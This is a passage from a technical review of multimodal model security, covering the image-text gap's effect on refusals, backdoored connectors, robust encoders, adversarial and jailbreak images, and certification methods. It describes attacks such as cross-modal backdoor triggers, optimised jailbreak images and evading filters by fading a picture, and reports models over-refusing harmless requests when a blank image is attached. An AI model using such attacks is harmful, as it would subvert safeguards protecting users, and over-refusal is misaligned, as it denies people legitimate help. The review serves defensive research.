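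On VLSafe, the correction reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.8% to 0.8% for the larger one. The smaller model's score on science questions fell from 68.0 to 66.1. Raising α too far made the models overcautious and their answers less useful.

This is causal evidence that the internal vectors control refusal, because the researchers changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence that the gap caused the original loss. On a second set of requests, made up of written jailbreaks, the smaller LLaVA answered unsafely 12.7% of the time without an image and 23.9% with a blank one. With a blank image and α = 1, the formula gives h_text, so the rate should have returned to about 12.7%, but it fell to 4.2%. This suggests the correction did more than undo the effect of the image.

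The method in *VLM-GUARD* pushes the vectors along a direction associated with refusal in the language model itself. It reduced harmful answers with a blank image from 34% to 6%, but it also reduced them from 42% to 6% for typed jailbreaks with no image, and so no image-induced shift to correct. A general push towards refusal could explain part of both results. Neither study's main results include a shift of equal size in an unrelated direction, or a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

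### Reducing the gap before the model is finished

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested whether models with larger gaps between image and text vectors are less safe. They measured the gap by comparing the mean and spread of the two sets of vectors at every layer. Across five open models, the correlation between the gap and the rate of unsafe answers was 0.71. It was 0.78 when they measured the gap earlier, after the stage that trains only the connector. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.88 with five models. The models were also not independent, since two were versions of LLaVA-1.5.

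Their training experiment is better evidence. They retrained LLaVA-1.5's connector with an added penalty,

(1/mn) × the sum of |v_a − t_b|² over all pairs,

where v_1 to v_m are the vectors for an image and t_1 to t_n are those for its caption. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two sets, so it rewards the connector for placing image vectors near text. It requires no examples of harmful requests. The researchers then completed the usual training and measured the share of unsafe answers, in per cent.

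| Test | Text only | Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with related harmful photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Requests with adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| Harmful requests written inside images | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

On average, the penalty recovered only about 15% of the safety lost when images were present. It recovered about 40% with harmful photographs, but made almost no difference when the harmful request was written in the picture. The model's average score on ten ordinary benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5. Unsafe answers fell more in ShareGPT4V (from 39.5% to 30.6%) and MiniGPT-4 (from 54.4% to 30.1%), but the researchers trained both on only part of the usual data.

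The evidence goes beyond correlation, because changing how the connector places image vectors changed how often the finished model gave unsafe answers. But the penalty may have had other effects, such as making the model rely less on its images. Its accuracy at reading text in photographs fell from 58.2% to 55.6%. The experiment suggests that the gap is one cause of the loss in LLaVA-type models, though probably not the main one for requests written inside images.

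### Do newer models still lose their refusals?

Safety training that includes images can remove most of the loss, even in old models. Liu, Shang and colleagues compared their correction with versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. After this training, the smaller model's unsafe rate on VLSafe with a blank image fell from 56.9% to 0.1% or less. Attaching an encoder to a language model therefore does not have to cause this loss.

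Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten recent open models on 472 harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rates of six of these models, in per cent.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
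| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 |

A blank image lowered the refusal rate by more than two percentage points in only two of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. It made Qwen3-VL-2B noticeably stricter.

The same reversal appears in commercial models. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The figures are again percentages.

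| Model | Harmless requests refused, no image → blank | Harmful requests answered, no image → blank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

For three of these models, the blank image prevented many more useful answers than harmful ones. Some open models still became less safe with a blank image. Pixtral-12B's rate of harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%, and LLaVA-1.5's rose by 39 percentage points. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found no category, such as open or commercial, that predicted whether a model's rate of harmful answers would rise or fall. They did not test newer commercial models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

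A shift towards refusal is compatible with the modality gap account, as the example with (2, 5) shows, but image vectors can't explain every such shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of the harmless requests without a system message or an image. A system message telling it to respond to the text raised this to 24%, and adding a mention of "any file attached" raised it to 40%, although no file was attached. This model may have learned to associate attachments with risk.

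Refusal in recent models still depends mainly on text. Li, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, whose removal substantially reduced refusals of harmful text, but no more than nine comparable neurons for harmful images in any model. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that the internal refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B is strongest for harmful text and weaker for harmful images.

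Li, Zhang and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral question about how to do the activity shown. InternVL3.5-8B refused 58% of the time when the picture depicted the harm and 89% when it contained the harmful request in writing. For GLM-4.1V, the figures were 10% and 62%. The loss of refusals for typed requests has mostly disappeared in newer models, but these models recognise harm less reliably when it isn't expressed in words.

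### Why large and small gaps can both be dangerous

A large gap can weaken safety training, but Chen, Yu and colleagues found that text jailbreaks transfer to speech most easily when the gap is small. These findings are compatible because they concern different requests.

| Request | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses it as text | It also refuses the other form | It may answer the other form |
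| The model answers it as text | It also answers the other form | It may refuse the other form |

The left-hand column follows from their theorem's bound of √(δ/2), which also applies when comparing the same request with and without a blank image. LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe differed by 55 percentage points between these conditions, so the KL divergence δ must have been at least 2 × 0.55², or about 0.6. A loss this large requires a gap, but a large divergence doesn't necessarily make the model unsafe, because it only removes the theorem's guarantee.

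InteractiveOmni had the largest measured gap of the speech models. Text jailbreaks lost more than half their effect on it when spoken, so the gap gave some protection. Plain harmful requests had an average harmfulness score of 0.07 when typed and 0.09 when spoken, so the model lost little of its safety on them. A gap can also weaken safety, as it did in LLaVA.

A small gap makes behaviour more predictable, but it makes images and speech only as safe as text. A developer who reduces the gap also needs a language model that resists text jailbreaks. No study here has changed the size of the gap in one model and then measured both effects, but Yang's training method could be used to do so. With a smaller gap, the model should refuse more plain harmful requests with images, while jailbreaks that work as text should become at least as effective in other forms.

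### Connectors from an untrusted source

A connector can also be dangerous because somebody has tampered with it. Some developers publish connectors as separate files, which others combine with an encoder and a language model from official sources. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a connector with a hidden trigger. The attacker has copies of the public encoder and language model but changes neither. The attack succeeds only if a developer installs the connector and the attacker can later submit inputs to the finished system.

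A connector is small enough to be overlooked. The one in LLaVA-1.5 has about 21 million parameters, roughly 0.3% as many as its smaller language model. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested their attack on PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge, which accept several modalities, but not on LLaVA.

They trained the connector so that vectors in one small region made the language model write a fixed, harmless phrase. The training examples came from only one modality. They then altered inputs from another modality until their vectors reached the same region. The trigger works across modalities because the connector maps images and sounds into a shared space, where both can reach that region. The table gives the percentage of altered inputs that produced the exact phrase.

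| System | Planted with images, triggered by images | Planted with images, triggered by sound | Planted with sound, triggered by images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 99.5 | 99.2 | 74.5 |
| NExT-GPT | 99.7 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| ChatBridge | 100.0 | 61.0 | 89.0 |

In the tests on PandaGPT, unaltered inputs never produced the phrase and the model's captions were about as good as before, so a developer who ran only ordinary quality tests would have noticed nothing wrong.

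Some of the cross-modal results are less practical than they look. The researchers altered sound after its conversion into features and text after its conversion into vectors, so only the image results involve files that a user could upload. The limit on image changes was as high as 32/255, twice that of the main attacks on commercial models. The tampering also added less than its success rates suggest. With PandaGPT's original connector, ordinary white-box attacks produced the same phrase from 81.5% of images and 98.5% of sounds, so an attacker with copies of all three parts can get much of the same effect without tampering. A hidden trigger might make more difference if the backbone resisted the desired output, but the researchers didn't test a harmful output.

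Repairing the connector was difficult. After 20 rounds of further training on clean data, altered images still succeeded 81% of the time and altered sounds 99%. Removing 30% of the connector had little effect. Removing 40% reduced success to between 4% and 25%, but also lowered the caption quality score from 0.185 to 0.165. JPEG compression stopped every altered image when the attacker had not prepared for it, but 83% to 93% succeeded when the attacker had.

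Training a replacement connector from scratch would remove anything hidden in the old one, but Wang, Bai and colleagues did not report doing this. It takes much less compute than training a whole model, and LLaVA's developers trained their connector from scratch in their first training stage. A developer who can't do this has to trust the connector's publisher, because official copies of the encoder and language model don't protect against a trigger in the connector.

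## What happens when the encoder is replaced with a robust one

Replacing a multimodal model's encoder with a robust one tests how much of the model's vulnerability comes from the encoder's fragility. Several groups have tried this on LLaVA since 2024. A robust encoder stops some attacks almost entirely and roughly halves the damage from others, but many attacks don't depend on the encoder's fragility.

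### Training CLIP to ignore perturbations

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. At each step the developer attacks the current version of the network, then adjusts its weights so that it gives the right output for the attacked image. For an image x with correct output y, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L is the loss. The maximum stands for an attacker who finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Because every step needs a new attack, the method often takes 5 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*. Early work therefore adapted the finished CLIP instead of training a robust encoder from scratch.

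One such method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match attacked ImageNet photographs to the right class names. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that this training does nothing to preserve CLIP's vectors for anything outside ImageNet's classes. The training also ignores the length of the vectors, which affects LLaVA's connector.

Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It starts from a copy of CLIP and, for each image x, minimises

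max over |z − x| ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²,

where φ is the encoder in training, φ_orig is the original CLIP, and z is any version of x within the budget. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's vector for the worst altered image and the old encoder's vector for the clean one.

Suppose CLIP represents a photograph of a bus as (3, 4), and an attacker can move this as far as (0, 8). The loss is the squared distance between the two, 9 + 16 = 25. If the attacker can get no further than (3, 4.5) after training, the loss falls to 0.25. The attacker could also leave the photograph unchanged, so the clean photograph's new vector must also lie within 0.5 of (3, 4). Because the new vector stays close to the old one, the connector and language model, which learned from the old vectors, can still work with the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE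 with two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

### Changing only the encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE and changed nothing else, as the repair test requires. They then ran white-box attacks on the whole modified system, so the attacker knew about the replacement. The table gives the results for a budget of 4/255.

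| Test | Original CLIP, clean | Original CLIP, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 3.1 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 1.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| Average | 76.2 | 1.0 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

The averages have no natural unit, because the caption rows are CIDEr scores and the other two are percentages of correct answers. Captions also count for more because CIDEr scores run higher, and they supply 63% of the original model's clean total. The averages are good enough for ranking encoders, but an average of 1.0 doesn't mean the model answered 1% of questions correctly.

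By this measure, FARE partly fixed the problem. With it, LLaVA kept about 40% of its clean score under attack, and that clean score was 15% lower than before. The same encoder raised OpenFlamingo's average score under attack from 0.4 to 14.3, even though OpenFlamingo has a different language model. A weakness in a shared encoder can therefore affect several models, and replacing the encoder can make them more robust.

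FARE did much better against targeted attacks. One altered photograph of a busy street made the original LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address, while LLaVA with FARE described the street. Schlarmann and colleagues report that encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted targeted attacks that changed the image too little for people to notice. These experiments are from 2024, but Zini and colleagues found ordinary encoders just as easy to disrupt in newer open models, so a repair is still needed.

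FARE's limits may come partly from which vectors it protects. According to Mei and colleagues, FARE was trained against attacks on the class token, which LLaVA doesn't use. When they attacked FARE's patch vectors instead, with a budget of 8/255 and no access to the language model, LLaVA's COCO score fell from 102.4 to 48.6.

### Encoders that were robust from the start

Malik and colleagues suspected that keeping FARE's vectors close to CLIP's original ones limited its robustness, so they tried encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially without that constraint. The most useful was AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP and was trained on a web-scale set of attacked images and their captions. LLaVA's old connector doesn't work with this encoder's vectors, so they repeated both stages of LLaVA's training with the new encoder.

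The table compares results under the study's strongest attack, a series of white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255. Captioning scores are CIDEr averaged over two datasets, and question answering scores are accuracy averaged over four.

| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
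| Ordinary CLIP, rest of model trained on attacks | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6 | under 1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of model trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Under attack, the new encoder scored 28 points higher than FARE in captioning and 11.7 points higher in question answering. It also scored higher on clean images. In a small test with 25 photographs and three target sentences, targeted attacks at this budget mostly succeeded against FARE but mostly failed against AdvXLCLIP-L.

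The connector and language model changed along with the encoder, so this is not strictly a repair of the encoder alone. But the retraining doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Malik and colleagues retrained LLaVA's whole language model around FARE, it scored 18.0 on COCO under the same attack, almost the same as the 17.9 in the main comparison.

They conclude that the critical factor is large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text, and that scale without text is not enough. The evidence that scale alone is not enough is thin, because the image-only encoder in their comparison was a smaller network trained on ImageNet and so lacked both scale and text. A better sign that text matters is that AdvXLCLIP-L beat two related encoders that were given further adversarial training on ImageNet's labels.

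Keeping the fragile encoder and training the parts after it to cope with attacks cut captioning scores on clean images by almost half and added no robustness (second row of the table). This makes sense if an attacker can give a photograph of a bus the same vectors as a photograph of a dog. The language model then receives the same input in both cases, so training it to write "bus" for those vectors makes it wrong about real dogs. With a robust encoder the two sets of vectors stay different, and the same training helped, mostly in question answering. It worked best when the encoder stayed fixed. When Malik and colleagues let the encoder change as well, question answering under attack still improved, from 25.9 to 28.3, but captioning fell from 41.6 to 35.1.

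Wang, Xie and colleagues got the same two results. When they adversarially trained a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, they got "a completely crashed model", but the same procedure improved a LLaVA with their own robust encoder. That encoder, trained from scratch on attacked images, correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet photographs under attack at 4/255, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 0% for CLIP. It is also larger than the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

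### How much of the weakness lies in the encoder

Malik and colleagues claim that adversarial vulnerability spreads primarily through the vision encoder. Their best evidence is a transfer test between versions of LLaVA that all started from the same language model. They computed adversarial images using one complete version and tested them on the others. The table gives COCO captioning scores for attacks at 8/255. AdvXL-H is one of the encoders that were trained further on ImageNet.

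| Attack computed on LLaVA with | Shown to CLIP version | Shown to FARE version | Shown to AdvXL-H version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 |

Images made to attack the CLIP version failed on AdvXL-H, but this proves little because AdvXL-H resists most perturbations. The bottom-left result is stronger evidence, because images that cut AdvXL-H's score by more than half barely affected the CLIP version, even though that version is extremely fragile and has a closely related language model. If these attacks had substantially exploited the language model, more of the damage should have carried over.

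Another experiment combined a robust encoder with ordinary CLIP in LLaVA. With only AdvXL-G, a larger relative of AdvXL-H, LLaVA scored 75.6 on COCO under a somewhat weaker attack at 8/255. Adding CLIP raised the clean score from 110.4 to 125.9 but reduced the attacked score to 10.9, close to the 8.4 of CLIP alone. The language model evidently doesn't fall back on the robust encoder when the two disagree, so "weakest link" is an accurate description for encoders used side by side.

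But a robust encoder still leaves much of the vulnerability in place. In the version with AdvXLCLIP-L and further adversarial training, the vectors for attacked and clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 after the connector. Yet the same version lost more than half its captioning score under the strongest attack. If the images in the two measurements are comparable, small changes in the vectors were enough to mislead the language model, and some of the remaining weakness lies in that model. Training only the connector and language model added 4.3 points in question answering, which suggests the same.

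All of this evidence concerns misperception. It supports Malik and colleagues' claim well for wrong captions and wrong answers about a picture, but the claim needs separate evidence for jailbreaks.

### Jailbreak images against a robust encoder

To test jailbreaks, Malik and colleagues used the white-box method that Qi and colleagues developed in 2023. They combined optimised images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic answers.

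| Encoder | Budget 16/255 | Budget 64/255 | Budget 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of model trained on attacks | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At the smallest budget, AdvXLCLIP-L reduced the share of prompts that produced toxic answers from about 48% to 18%, although its training did not involve jailbreaks. The remaining 18% may have little to do with the image, since prompts like these often produce toxic text by themselves. The results include no count for unaltered images, but in Qi's experiments on MiniGPT-4, 35% of the answers were toxic without an attack.

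The counts probably understate what a good attacker could do. The count for CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the budget grew from 16/255 to 64/255, even though the larger budget allows every image the smaller one does, so the search missed images it could have used.

These results are compatible with Schaeffer's failed transfers if the connector and backbone determine which vectors produce a harmful answer, and the encoder determines how far a limited change to the pixels can move its output vectors. A robust encoder would then prevent an attacker from producing many of the harmful vectors.

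The weak point of this defence is the budget, which a malicious user can exceed. At 128/255, FARE produced more toxic answers than ordinary CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L was more robust at that budget, but Malik and colleagues didn't report a test with unlimited changes. The test also measured toxic language, which is easier to elicit than useful help with a harmful request.

### Adding noise when the model runs

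A developer who can't replace the encoder can try to disrupt the attack before it reaches the encoder. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image as the model received it. With ordinary CLIP, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders and barely affected clean images. Noise disrupts the precise pattern of pixel changes that an attack depends on, but it hardly changes a clean photograph's vectors. It raised the average similarity between attacked and clean vectors from 0.53 to 0.71. Warning the model in the prompt that the image might be altered made little difference.

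Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the noise, using a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the loss for one image, the attacker maximises its average over several noisy copies,

(1/K) × the sum of L(x + δ + η_k) for k = 1 to K,

where each η_k is a fresh sample of noise. A perturbation that survives all K samples will probably survive the one the defender adds. The defence still helped substantially against this attack. The test is reassuring only up to a point, because an attacker can average over more copies or take more steps, and Malik and colleagues concede that the protection doesn't extend to a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. Their more detailed results for different amounts of noise assume an attacker who doesn't know about it.

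Most other research on such defences makes that assumption throughout. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls it the standard setting and justifies it by supposing that attackers can download the public model but don't know what the user has added. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol, using CLIP as an image classifier. Its defence measures how far an image's vector moves under weak and strong noise, and uses this to decide whether to correct the vector and by how much.

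Across 12 datasets, the average accuracy of the best earlier defence of this kind fell from 55.9% at 1/255 to 13.3% at 16/255, even though the attacker didn't know about any defence. ReACT-CLIP averaged 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. With a longer attack on nine of the datasets, its accuracy rose from 59.0% at 1/255 to 64.3% at 16/255.

Accuracy that rises with the attacker's budget suggests that the attacks weren't optimised against the defended system. An attacker who did that could always use a smaller perturbation, so a larger budget would never help the defender. Malik, Aremu and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so their defence leaves some uncorrected. An informed attacker could exploit this. The results show that ReACT-CLIP works well against images already made to attack plain CLIP, but not how well it would work against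 attackers who knew about it.

### Robust encoders as a tool for attackers

Attackers can also use a published robust encoder. Mei and colleagues computed their encoder-only attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, on ordinary CLIP and on the robust encoders TeCoA and FARE, then tested the images on models with other encoders. The table gives COCO captioning scores.

| Attack computed on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
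|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made using ordinary CLIP barely affected Qwen-VL, while those made using FARE lowered its score by more than a quarter. Mei and colleagues' explanation is that a small, fine-grained pattern is enough to fool ordinary CLIP but doesn't affect other encoders. That pattern doesn't work on a robust encoder, so the attacker has to change what the picture appears to show, which also affects other encoders. This agrees with the evidence from commercial models that encoders from different families share some features.

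In the transfer test by Malik and colleagues, images made on FARE did great damage to the version with CLIP, the encoder FARE is derived from, but images made on the more robust AdvXL-H did little. Robustness alone therefore doesn't make an encoder a good source of attacks. Malik's study and Mei's used different attacks and budgets, and nobody seems to have run Mei's encoder-only attack on AdvXL-H or AdvXLCLIP-L, which would help to settle the matter.

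If the effect is general, a developer who installs and publishes a robust encoder protects their own users but helps attackers target everyone who still uses an ordinary one. Mei and colleagues describe this problem as unresolved.

### Attacks that a robust encoder leaves untouched

Adversarial training only teaches the encoder to correctly represent images that differ slightly from ordinary ones. It doesn't prevent failures that occur when the encoder is already correct, such as the instructions that appeared when Gemini's software shrank an image, jailbreaks in typed or spoken words, and refusals that disappear when a user attaches a blank picture. A connector with a hidden trigger also remains dangerous, because an attacker who can choose any picture may not need a small perturbation to activate it.

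Text inside images is especially difficult to handle because users want the encoder to read it. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their most robust model, the optimisation began to produce readable words in the image. Faint patterns no longer worked, and text was one of the most effective remaining ways to change the answer. FARE already reads text worse than CLIP does. In Malik and colleagues' tests on clean TextVQA images, it scored 31.0, compared with 42.9 for CLIP and 39.0 for AdvXLCLIP-L.

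Robust encoders can also do worse than ordinary ones on images that are damaged but not attacked. Malik and colleagues applied common kinds of damage to COCO photographs at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and most severe loss of contrast, the captioning score fell by 31% with ordinary CLIP, 94% with FARE and 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L. For simulated fog, the drops were 14%, 84% and 61%. However, AdvXLCLIP-L was slightly more robust than CLIP to random noise and JPEG compression.

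A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore faint patterns, and the real content of a faded photograph is also faint. An attacker who wants a content filter to miss a picture might then only need to reduce its contrast, which doesn't require access to the model or computing gradients.

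## What a security argument for an assembled system has to show

A robust encoder raises a model's scores against attacks researchers have tried, but a developer also needs to know about attacks nobody has tried yet. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from software and hardware verification, suits systems built from parts. Engineers prove a guarantee about one part and then assume it when they check the next, so they don't have to analyse the whole system at once.

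### Two claims that have to meet

Let E be the encoder, x an ordinary image, t the user's text and B the backbone, with the connector counted as part of B. The argument needs two claims:

1. For every permitted change δ to the image, |E(x + δ) − E(x)| ≤ r.
2. For every vector v with |v − E(x)| ≤ r, and for every text t, the answer B(v, t) is acceptable.

If both claims hold, the system's answer is acceptable for every permitted change and every text. The second claim doesn't involve pixels, so engineers can check it without knowing how the encoder works.

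For a simple classifier, the second claim is a matter of geometry. CLIP can label a photograph by choosing the label text whose vector is at the smallest angle to the photograph's vector. Suppose the vectors for "bus" and "tram" are at right angles, and the photograph's vector lies between them, 15 degrees from "bus". To change the label, an attacker must turn the photograph's vector at least 30 degrees, to the midpoint. The label therefore stays the same as long as the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean vectors is above cos 30°, or about 0.87. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this limit.

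No such formula exists for a language model. The claim has to cover every text, and there are too many to check one by one. It also needs a definition of "acceptable" that a computer can check, which might mean a true caption, a refusal or the absence of a forbidden action. For current models, the claim may be false at any useful r. Even for the most robust LLaVA that Malik and colleagues trained, attacks that seemed to move the vectors only slightly cut its captioning score by more than half.

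The first claim is also limited because it assumes that the attacker changes an ordinary image only slightly. A malicious user can submit any image, so defending against one would require the second claim to hold for everything the encoder can output. Jain and colleagues note that certification suits single perception components but remains hard for the later stages, where the model combines its inputs, writes an answer and follows instructions.

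### How much each part can magnify a change

One way to prove the first claim is to limit how much the encoder can magnify a change. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × |x − y|

for all inputs x and y. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, summarise how to calculate it. For a connector that is a single matrix, K is the largest singular value. (Mei and colleagues used the smallest one to show how much of an attack must get through.)

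When one part feeds another, their constants multiply. If the encoder's constant is 10, the connector's is 2 and the backbone's is 50, the system can magnify a change by up to 10 × 2 × 50 = 1,000. To keep the change in the output below 1, the developer would have to limit changes in the image to a length below 0.001.

The product is an upper limit, and it can be far above the true constant. Suppose one part doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second, and the next part does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Such overestimates can compound over dozens of layers. Calculating the exact constant is impractical for large networks, even ones simpler than those in a multimodal model.

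Self-attention, which both CLIP and the usual backbones depend on, adds a difficulty. It replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all of them, giving more weight to those that have a larger dot product with the vector being replaced. Kim and colleagues proved that the standard version has no global Lipschitz constant. Take three vectors of one number each, 0, s and −s, and set the layer's learned weights to 1. The first vector gives equal weight to all three, so its output is their average, 0. If an attacker raises it slightly, it gives more weight to s and less to −s, and its output rises (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as its input. That factor is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no constant bounds it for every s.

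This doesn't rule out a bound for real systems. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite, so their size is limited and a bound exists. But that bound may not be useful. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds for attention grow with both input size and sequence length, and LLaVA-1.5 adds 576 vectors to the sequence for each image. Kim and colleagues designed a different form of attention that has a global bound, though this bound also grows with sequence length. A developer who wanted to use this form of attention would have to train new networks instead of reusing public ones.

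### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees without analysis of the network's interior. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. After a small change to the original image, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the standard formula. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, get the winning answer, no change shorter than

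R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The length of a change, also called its L2 size, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

With noise of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 90% agreement, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 4/255 makes a change of length 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is 19 times the certified radius. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image would move each value by only about a fifth of one intensity step (1/255).

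More noise doesn't close the gap, because at 90% agreement a radius of 6.1 needs noise of about 4.7, nearly five times the full range of a pixel, which would destroy the picture. Higher agreement helps only a little, because the developer has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, p could be as low as 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, and R would be 3.2σ, or 0.8 with noise of 0.25.

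The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because a guarantee for every change of length 6.1 would be stronger than the developer needs. It would also cover large changes to a few pixels, which a budget of 4/255 excludes.

Xia and colleagues applied smoothing to an encoder's vectors instead of to labels, which is the closest anyone has come to the first claim. Their smoothed encoder outputs the average vector over many noisy copies. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' vectors and the clean image's vector, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any change of length up to ε, the smoothed vector's similarity to the clean one is at least

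2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

If c is 0.96, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, the result is 0.88. The bus classifier needs a similarity above 0.87, so in this example both claims hold and no change of length up to 0.25 can switch the label from bus to tram.

Real encoders are less steady under noise. With σ at 0.5, CLIP's similarity was guaranteed to stay at or above 0.5 only within an average radius of 0.10. The researchers raised that radius to 0.46 by adding one network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the encoder's output vectors. They trained both networks on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on other photographs from the same classes, so results on screenshots or documents may be worse.

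They also attacked the protected encoder directly. Changes of length 4 pushed the similarity below 0.5 for 42% of images, and changes of length 8 did so for 95%. A better proof might therefore extend the guarantee beyond 0.46, but extending it to 6.1 for every image would require a better encoder, because with this one the guarantee would be false for many images.

The certified results also apply to CLIP's summary of the whole image, not to the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. Xia and colleagues did not certify a complete multimodal model, which they call expensive and challenging. Instead, they tested smoothed encoders inside LLaVA-1.5, using eight noisy copies of each image, against existing attacks that change each pixel value by up to 16/255. One attack on captions produced the attacker's chosen description 93% of the time without smoothing and 3% with it. This is encouraging, but the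 attacks' changes to an image can have a Euclidean length of up to 24, far outside any certified radius, so a stronger attack might succeed.

### Certifying what a model writes

Smoothing counts how often a model gives each answer, but a language model rarely writes exactly the same sentence twice. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model to sort the answers into a few classes. The classes might be harmful and harmless answers, the commands that a robot accepts, or groups of answers that mean the same thing. The method treats the multimodal model as a single unit, so it needs neither of the two claims about the model's parts.

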